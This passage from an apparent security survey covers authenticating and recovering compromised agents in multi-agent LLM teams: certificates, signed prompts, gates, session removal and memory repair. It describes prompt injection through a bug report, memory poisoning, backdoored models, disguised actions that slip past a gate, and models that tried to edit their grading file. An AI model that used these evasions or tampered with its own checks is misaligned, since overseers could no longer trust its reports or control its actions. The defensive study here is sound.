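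Zhou also trained backdoors into three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With as few as ten prompts, the replay test detected about 99% of them, because the training had changed the models' answers even to innocent prompts. Zhou acknowledges that more careful training might produce a backdoor that changes those answers less.

#### Results in a team of agents

In a five-agent research team using Claude models, Zhou's system detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. It added about 10 milliseconds to runs that took a minute. Six of the attacks failed a signature, hash or rule check. In one of these, the certificate listed Claude Sonnet 4 but the agent called Claude Haiku 4.5, which the system detected because it could observe which model the agent called. A provider that swapped models behind the same name would have passed that check. The seventh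 attack, in which an agent sent the attacker's text in place of its model's output, required a replay to detect, and the verifier found it after the team had finished.

An agent that nobody can check weakens the results of every agent after it. If D's model is too variable to replay, replaying E can confirm that E reviewed D's patch faithfully, but not where the patch came from.

Zhou's threat model lets an attacker take over some of the agents, but assumes that certificate authorities, people and organisations stay honest. The log's operator must also keep every record in the right order. In the release team, D's operator therefore needs to keep the certificate-signing key away from D's host. An attacker with the key could approve a malicious tool and obtain a certificate with a matching hash.

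### Checking an agent's state or checking its actions

A certificate describes D at the time of issue. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, add a live examination. Before issuing a credential, an issuer gives the agent a prompt and looks in the answer for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the model. The issuer also tries out the tools the agent claims to have. When E later meets D, it makes two further checks:

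1. In the readiness probe, E sends a small task with a deadline. D might have to summarise a text, look up the date and compute a hash, using the tools E names.
2. In the context check, both agents hash their record of the conversation. D signs its hash, and E compares it with its own.

These checks detect when an agent is overloaded, has lost a tool or has lost the conversation history after a restart. The complete procedure took about 13.5 seconds, even with 50 pairs of agents at once. Authentication took roughly half of that time, mostly because it had to wait for a blockchain that stores the agents' identifiers.

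An attacker on D's host can pass both checks. The attacker can let D's own model and tools complete the probe, then change the next patch. For the context check, the attacker can hash a clean copy of the conversation and give the model a different one. Xu and colleagues claim to prove that an adversary who may corrupt agents can't do this. However, their proof treats a signature on the wrong hash as a forgery, and an attacker who controls D can sign with D's real key. The live examination doesn't include the watermark, so a change of model after issue can go unnoticed.

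*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) focuses more on each request D makes than on D's state. D signs the request together with an identifier for the policy that governs it. A checkpoint at the receiving tool verifies the signature, fetches the policy itself and decides whether the request is allowed. D can't choose a weaker policy, because the checkpoint combines the organisation's rules with the tool's own and permits only what both allow. A rule can also require signed proof that an earlier step took place, such as F's test result before H publishes.

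This arrangement still depends on the checkpoint's code running correctly and on the servers that hold policies and public keys being trustworthy. An attacker who controls D's operating system can disable a checkpoint on D's host, but the checkpoint on H's host still works, so requests from D to H remain subject to H's rules. Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system blocked every attack and no legitimate requests in 174 test cases of their own. Rajagopalan's company, MACAW Security, develops the system.

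#### Signed prompts and a chained history

The companion paper, *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), covers the instructions and memory that lead to a request. In its scheme, each prompt carries a signature, a link to the prompt it came from and the text of the user's original request. A derived prompt can lose permissions but never gain them. If the operator asks D to fix the login bug and denies access to passwords, every later prompt in that chain inherits the denial.

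The agent's history forms a hash chain:

```
new hash = SHA-256(old hash, signature on the request, result)
```

Someone who later inserts "the user is an administrator" into the stored history breaks the chain. The chain goes further than AgentDID's single comparison because it connects each entry to the request that produced it. But it only protects entries after they arrive, so if D fetches a bug report through an approved tool, any hostile instructions in the report enter the history with valid signatures.

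Rajagopalan and Rao assume that the model provider is honest, so their design doesn't address a substituted model. They also state that the design doesn't verify intent or stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has. An optional AI model can compare each action with the user's original request, but its judgement lacks the mathematical guarantees of the signatures.

### Telling an update from tampering

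A hash changes whether the operator installs a security fix or an attacker installs a back door. To tell them apart, E has to check who approved the change. The operator can sign a new list of tools with a key that isn't on D's host, and include a version number so that nobody can bring back an old list with a known flaw. If D's new hash doesn't match a signed list, the change counts as tampering until someone explains it.

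The signature shows only that the operator approved the new version. If the maker of the test runner has been compromised, the operator may sign a malicious version in good faith. The operator can reduce this risk by building open-source tools from reviewed code and by trying new versions on a machine without D's keys.

Frequent updates create pressure to approve them automatically. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each changing weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year. These take little computing, but people may approve so many changes carelessly, as with signature requests. Zhou suggests letting a certificate accept a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool. That range would also admit a malicious version 2.1, so this approach is better suited to tools that can do little harm than to D's test runner, which executes code.

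Hosted models are harder to verify because a provider may update a model without changing its name. Testing the model's output might detect a difference but can't show whether the change was authorised. The operator can ask the provider for fixed version names and signed notices of changes, but still has to trust the provider to keep those names fixed and report every change.

### Fixed authority for an agent that keeps learning

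Some agents are meant to change. D might learn from each review, write new helper programs for itself and fine-tune its weights every night. A credential tied to all of these would be out of date by morning. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the weights, memory, skills and tool versions out of the agent's identity, which is a hash of only its mandate, its forbidden actions and the limit on its authority. Anyone can recompute this hash when the agent starts.

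A gate checks each of the agent's actions before it takes effect and classifies it by that effect, whatever the agent calls it. If D labels an edit "update value" but the edit changes a test file, the gate treats it as tampering with tests. The gate also checks combinations of actions. It may allow D to read a password and to send network messages, but it blocks D from sending the password over the network. D may tighten its own limits freely, but loosening them requires the operator's signature and changes the identity hash.

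Qin and colleagues prove that whatever the agent learns, the probability of exceeding its authority is at most the sum of three terms:

```
gate misjudges an effect + someone bypasses the gate + someone breaks the cryptography
```

The proof holds only if nothing the agent learns can rewrite the gate or its limits. In software-repair tests without the gate, two small models tried in 27% and 31% of runs to edit the file used to grade them, including all 12 runs of each model's worst task. With the gate, no forbidden edits took place.

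The gate's reliability depended on how it recognised effects. Qin and colleagues tried to get past it with 32 disguised actions, such as reaching a protected file through a link with a harmless name. A list of forbidden names let through 75% of them, and checking the real file path let through 25%. The only version that stopped them all also watched which files the program opened while running. These tests covered a limited set of file operations. Qin and colleagues state that no perfectly reliable gate is possible in general for arbitrary programs, which D runs all day.

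A valid certificate from Zhou's system indicates to E that D still has the approved tools, but the hash from Qin and colleagues indicates only which limits the operator set. D may have changed completely within those limits. Neither the certificate nor the hash shows that the gate or verifier is running. An attacker who controls D's host could display the correct hash and bypass a gate on the same machine, which is the second term in the sum. The operator could put the gate on another machine or in a trusted execution environment.

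### D's test runner changes in mid-session

Suppose the team is in epoch 12 when D's test runner changes from version 2.0 to 2.1. The hashes of the program file and of D's tool list change, but the hash of the weights doesn't. In MLS, D keeps the same leaf, keys and credential, so the tree hash and the group context stay the same and E still accepts D's signatures. No other agent notices the change unless the application adds a check.

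Who can notice depends on what changed and who looks:

| Change | Hash that changes | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Program file of a local tool | Tool's code and tool list | A verifier whose evidence includes a new measurement of the file |
| Description of a remote tool | Description and tool list | D's harness, or a proxy that carries D's tool calls |
| Code of a remote tool, same description | None that D or E can compute | The tool's owner; others only from odd results |
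| Weights file on D's host | Model file | A verifier, when the model next loads |
| Weights in memory | None, unless something measures the memory | Perhaps D's operator, by testing the output |
| Model on a provider's servers | None on D's host | D's operator, by testing the output, if the weights are public |

An attacker who controls D's host can silence any check that runs there, including the harness in the second row.

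MLS doesn't need a new epoch just because a tool has changed, since the session's keys are as secret as before. D could announce the operator's signed list of tools in an ordinary message, and the others could check it and continue in epoch 12. But if D's credential contains the tool hash, as Zhou's certificate would, the new hash requires a new credential. D then has to put that credential into its leaf, which takes a commit and starts epoch 13. A planned update could go like this:

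1. The operator checks version 2.1 and signs the new tool list on a separate machine.
2. D stops sending patches and installs the new version.
3. The issuer compares D's new measurements with the signed list and issues a new credential.
4. D commits a leaf with the new credential, or asks A to commit it if only A may do so.
5. The other agents check the credential, accept the commit and resume work with D.

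Because each of D's MLS signatures is tied to its epoch, the new epoch helps if someone later finds a flaw in version 2.1. If the team kept the signed messages and the session's records, it can tell which of D's messages belong to the period when D's credential listed that version.

If the operator didn't approve the change, a commit by D doesn't fix the problem, because the altered test runner may be able to read the new keys too. The others should stop relying on any test results D has produced since they last knew the tool was sound, and hold back any patches that depended on those results. A can then start a new epoch without D.

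### When hostile text steers an unchanged agent

Prompt injection doesn't require access to D's host. Suppose the attacker describes a real login problem in the bug report and claims that the fix requires a certain software library, which the attacker controls. B passes the report on, and D adds the library and signs the patch.

Every check on D's key, weights and tools succeeds, and D's history contains the report exactly as B sent it. A replay makes the patch look more legitimate, because the declared model, given the same report, is likely to add the same library again. Zhou's log lets investigators trace the bad text to its source afterwards but doesn't stop it. Zhou reports that all 2,596 security attacks succeeded in a published set of tests on an unprotected NVIDIA research assistant.

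Limits on D's actions still reduce the damage, because they don't depend on why D makes a request. In one of Rajagopalan and Rao's examples, a poisoned document leads a model to request a file of credentials. The request has a valid signature, but the policy denies access to such files, so the tool refuses. The release team could set limits like these:

- D may edit source files but not tests, build scripts or its own permissions.
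- D may contact the team's code repository but no other network address.
- D may not read signing keys or publish packages.
- A patch that adds a library needs approval from a person.

With these rules enforced outside D's host, the text can't make D leak a key or publish a package itself. The last rule also catches the attacker's library, if the person recognises it as dangerous.

These limits, like a separate signer's rules, can't stop a subtler bug report that asks for a small change to an ordinary source file, such as making a login check accept one extra password. E has to find the flaw in the code, and is more likely to find it if it reviews the patch against the operator's original request before reading the bug report, since the report could mislead E's model too.

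## How is a compromised agent removed and readmitted?

While an attacker controls D's host, D's own key updates can't shut the attacker out. Beurdouche and colleagues point out that if the attacker also takes an active part in the session as D, the honest members can regain secrecy only by removing D. The removal itself is a single commit. Getting D back takes longer, because its operator has to replace everything the attacker could have copied or changed:

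1. A detector or a person notices that D may be compromised.
2. Someone with the authority to do so orders D's removal.
3. A issues a Remove commit, and the other six agents process it.
4. The operator revokes D's credential and its tokens for outside services, and deletes its unused KeyPackages.
5. The operator saves the logs and a copy of the disk, then rebuilds D on a clean machine from trusted software.
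6. The rebuilt D generates new keys.
7. D's hardware produces fresh evidence of what the machine has loaded.
8. The issuer checks the evidence and certifies the new keys.
9. A adds D to the session as a new member.

The third and fourth steps should happen together if possible. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends starting with measures that work even when nobody knows how the attacker got in, such as revoking credentials, blocking outgoing connections and making shared storage read-only.

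| If the team omits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The authorised order | A false alarm or an attacker gets an honest agent removed |
| The Remove commit | D's host keeps receiving the session's new keys |
| Revoking the credential | The attacker starts or joins other sessions as D |
| Revoking outside tokens | D's host keeps its access to the code repository and other services |
| Deleting old KeyPackages | A readmits D with a KeyPackage whose private keys the attacker has |
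| The rebuild | The attacker reads D's new keys as D generates them |
| New keys | The attacker uses copies of the old keys to act as the rebuilt D |
| Fresh evidence | The issuer certifies keys that are on the compromised host |
| The new credential | The other agents can't link the new keys to D |

### Detection and the decision to remove

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on attacks that changed an agent's memory, instructions or settings. A tool that compared files before and after each run caught 52 of 55 attacks but also flagged 32 of 60 ordinary runs. A more selective detector flagged 3 ordinary runs, but it could assess only 23 of the attacks and caught 15 of those. If every alarm removed D automatically, the first tool would interrupt about half of D's ordinary runs. The attackers in these tests had no direct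 access to the host, whereas an attacker on D's host could switch off a detector running there.

An agent can also look for incidents itself. In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), agents checked for harm after each tool call, repaired it with their own tools, and wrote a rule to prevent a repeat. Detection succeeded more than 90% of the time, and repair and prevention more than 95%. This could help when D makes a mistake, but an attacker who controls D's host also controls the program that runs the checks.

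The team can respond to an alarm in two stages. First, the other agents hold D's patches and the operator suspends D's tokens. Both steps are easy to reverse. Then the operator decides whether to remove D. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) likewise recommends staged containment, which limits an agent's actions, communication and ability to copy itself.

### How long the attacker has

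Each agent is exposed to D until that agent has processed the removal:

```
exposure = detection delay + decision time + delivery time
```

Suppose an attacker breaks in at 9:00 and a detector raises the alarm at 9:40. The operator confirms it, and A issues the commit at 9:45. B, C, E, F and G process the commit at 9:46, but H has a bad connection and doesn't receive it until 10:10. The first five agents are exposed for 46 minutes and H for 70. Until 10:10, D can read what H sends, and H still accepts D's signature. One slow agent can therefore prolong the exposure, which matters especially if that agent publishes the software.

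Access to outside services can last longer. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they don't notice when the issuer stops trusting D. In the worst case, D's host obtains a new token just before the issuer cuts it off at 9:45:

| Token lifetime | Token works until | Time since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 9:50 | 50 minutes |
| 1 hour | 10:45 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
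| 24 hours | 9:45 the next day | 24 hours 45 minutes |

With a one-hour token, D's host can use the code repository for almost an hour after most of the team has stopped accepting D's messages. SAGA's access tokens also keep working until they expire or run out of requests. A service that checks every request with the issuer could refuse D at 9:45, but it would depend on the issuer being available. If nobody reports the removal to the issuer, D's host can keep renewing its tokens, so a short lifetime doesn't help.

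### Rebuilding D without restoring the attack

The operator needs to keep D's backups on another machine that D's host can't reach. In tests by Chen, Denis and colleagues, backups under a separate account restored the agent's files after all eight attacks. Backups under the agent's own account worked after ordinary corruption but failed when an attack also destroyed them. A separate account on D's host wouldn't be enough, because an attacker with full control of the host could reach both accounts.

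The operator also has to choose which backup to restore. The researchers told their system which one was clean, but D's operator may not know when the break-in happened. A recent backup may contain the attacker's changes, while restoring an older one loses more legitimate work.

#### Mixing old files with new conclusions

Even an accurate backup can be dangerous if D restores only part of its state. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, demonstrate this with an agent preparing a software release:

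1. The agent saves a checkpoint of the files, which contain malware.
2. It removes the malware, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed.
3. An attacker's instructions cause a harmless-looking failure, and the user rolls the files back to the checkpoint.
4. The malware returns, but the agent still has the record of the passed scan, so it releases the files.

The scan result is genuine, but it now applies to files the scanner never approved. So if D's operator restores old source files, the team has to discard every test result and review from later versions.

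Wu and colleagues restored checkpoints in 1,735 runs on five agent systems. In 67.2% of the runs, some internal state that could change the task's outcome no longer matched the checkpoint. Because this figure counts any such mismatch, it isn't the share of runs that an attacker could exploit. However, they built attacks from 30 of the confirmed failures, and all of them worked.

The system that saved the whole machine, including running programs, had no such mismatches. But restoring D from a whole-machine snapshot would also bring back the old keys, and the attacker's software if it was already there when the snapshot was taken.

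Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint doesn't undo its actions in outside services. In another attack, an agent paid an invoice, failed before recording the payment, returned to its last checkpoint and paid again under the same approval. Services can prevent the double payment by giving each approval a unique identifier and refusing to accept the same identifier twice. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent may also regain permissions that should have lapsed.

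#### Restoring the old session

Suppose D's removal started epoch 13 and the operator restores D's session state from epoch 12. D can't read the team's new messages, but it can still exchange messages with H if H hasn't processed the removal. If the session accepts external commits and D's old credential is still valid, D or an attacker with a copy of D's old signature key may be able to rejoin.

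The operator should therefore discard the old session state and have D join as a new member. A key exported from the old session doesn't prove D's identity, because the attacker may have it too. The new D can't decrypt messages sent while it was out of the session, so A has to send it whatever it needs for its work.

Some operators may prefer to replace agents rather than repair them. Nichols and colleagues suggest disposable agents, cloned from a validated template for a single job. The Coalition for Secure AI's *The Future of Agentic Security* (2026) recommends starting each run from a cryptographically verified image and destroying the agent's memory afterwards. This would stop an attack from surviving in D's files between runs, but D would lose what it had learned. Any flaw in the template would also reappear in every new copy.

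### When the rebuild software is compromised

A clean machine doesn't help if the attacker has altered the software the operator installs on it. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) reduces this risk with threshold signing. A computer accepts an update only if at least t of n designated keys have signed it. An attacker who steals t − 1 keys can't approve an update, and the maintainers can lose n − t keys and still issue one. If two of three keys must sign, the system tolerates one stolen or lost key.

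Threshold signing doesn't help if every signer approves the same malicious file. This could happen if the attacker controls the machine that builds D's software and the signers only check that the hash matches that machine's output. To prevent this, two separate machines could build the software from the same reviewed source code, and the signers could refuse to sign if the results differ. The comparison requires a build process that produces identical files each time.

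The release team needs to be especially careful because D may run software that the team itself produces. If D's malicious patch went into a package before 9:45, rebuilding D from the latest package would reinstall the attacker's code. D would still pass attestation, because that package's hash would be on the verifier's approved list. Rebuilding from a version that predates the break-in avoids the patch, but that version may still have the flaw that let the attacker in. The operator would have to fix the flaw separately before reconnecting D.

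Even a careful rebuild doesn't prove that D works as intended. Nichols and colleagues note that nobody can fully verify a newly published model, and that verifying an agent after an attack is even harder. A can limit the risk by readmitting D with fewer permissions at first, for example by requiring a person to approve each of its patches.

### When A is the compromised agent

In a session where only A may commit, the other agents can't remove A, and Chapman doesn't describe how to replace the committer. MLS lets a session accept proposals from an approved outsider, such as the operator, but a member still has to commit them, and A could refuse.

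The remaining agents have to abandon the session and start another without A. In SLIM, a new moderator also requires a new channel, because the moderator's identity is part of the channel's identifier. The operator could name B as the deputy in advance, then send every agent a signed order to join B's new session. The order mustn't travel through A. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a compromised coordinator can lie to each agent about what people have approved or what the other agents have found.

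### When some agents miss the removal

If the removal commit reaches only some of the remaining members, the session splits. In the example, A and five others are in epoch 13 between 9:46 and 10:10, while H is still in epoch 12 with D. Chapman requires A to deliver the commit to every remaining member but doesn't specify how to repair a partial delivery. The agents have to fail closed by dropping the session and setting up a new one, rather than continuing with part of the team.

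Automatic rejoining would be quicker but riskier. H would depend on the delivery service for a description of the current session, and a dishonest service could supply an old one that still includes D. Beurdouche and colleagues add that a malicious member who has caused a split could publish a corrupted description to keep its victims out.

Failing closed works only if the agents notice the split. A can ask each agent to acknowledge the new epoch, but that doesn't warn H if H's connection is down. The team could require A to send a signed, timestamped message every minute, and have each agent stop work after two minutes without one. H would then stop by about 9:47 instead of accepting D's messages until 10:10. The attacker on D's host can't forge these messages, but the whole team would stop if someone blocked them.

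### When the attacker gets honest agents removed

The attacker may want E and F removed, because they review and test D's patches. Letting only A commit stops D from removing them directly, but the attacker could still send E hostile text that makes it behave strangely and triggers a detector. If A responds by removing E automatically, the attacker gets the removal it wanted.

Threshold signing could protect removals too. Each agent would accept a Remove commit only if it came with an order signed with two of the operator's three keys, which are kept on separate machines. The order would name the agent, the session and the epoch, so nobody could reuse it later. A could attach the order in MLS's additional authenticated data field. All the agents must apply this rule, or a removal could split the session.

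If the second person needs 30 minutes to sign, this protection extends the five agents' exposure from 46 to 76 minutes. The team could let one key suspend an agent but require two to remove it. H should also require approval from E and F by name, not from whichever reviewers are still in the session. Removing E would then block the release instead of making it easier.

### What removal can't undo

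An attacker who controlled D's host could read everything the team sent D before the removal, and still has that information after the session keys are changed. If those messages contained a database password, the operator has to change it at the database, even if the password belonged to another agent. If H published a package with D's patch at 9:30, H can withdraw it and issue a corrected version, but some customers may already have installed the original.

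The messages D signed also remain valid. In Chapman's profile, a signed object with no expiry date never expires unless the receiver sets a limit, so an old one from D that E finds in its memory still passes E's checks. A message from D could also be waiting in a queue for an offline agent. Chapman requires the receiver to check queued messages when they leave the queue, which would be a good time to check a list of removed agents too.

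#### Tracing D's messages through other agents' memory

Suppose D tells C at 9:20 that the login tests are obsolete. C deletes them and stores a note that the project no longer needs them. A copies the note into its plan, and F skips the tests. Deleting D's message would still leave the false claim in the memory of C, A and F, under their own names.

The operator can find these copies only if each memory entry records who wrote it, when it arrived, and which messages or entries it came from. They can then start with everything D sent after the team last had good evidence that D was sound, and follow the links to C's note, A's plan and F's test results. The search should use the arrival times that receivers recorded, because an attacker with D's key could have backdated D's messages.

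*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends quarantining suspicious entries and saving their history before deleting anything, since deletion could destroy the evidence needed to find other suspicious entries. It also notes that a repair is complete only for the copies the search has found. The agents should stop synchronising their memories during the search, or F might copy the false note back from A after the operator cleans F's memory.

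#### Measured repairs

Experiments suggest that finding malicious memory entries is harder than recovering once they are gone. In *MemPoison* (2026), agents returned to normal behaviour in more than 90% of cases after researchers deleted a known malicious entry. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked agents in general terms to repair their memory, without identifying the malicious entry. In 56.1% of the poisoned cases, the agents removed or neutralised it without losing any required good memories.

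Records of origin help with the search. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test of seven ways to clean up 30 malicious entries. The score combined how well each method removed bad entries, kept good ones, and stopped the bad ones from coming back. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while software that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036. The developer of the memory system also built the benchmark, so the figures need independent confirmation. The release team would also have to mark D's messages as untrusted after the fact, because it trusted D when it stored them.

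None of the automatic methods that preserved good memories could remove a malicious instruction embedded in an otherwise correct entry from a trusted source. If C's note contains a useful list of working tests as well as the malicious instruction, a person has to separate them.

These experiments cover parts of the recovery, but a search found no published experiment that takes an agent through all of it, from detection and removal to a rebuild and readmission to an encrypted session. *Always-On Agents* describes a similar gap in rollback research, where researchers often propose mechanisms but almost never measure how well those mechanisms restore an agent.
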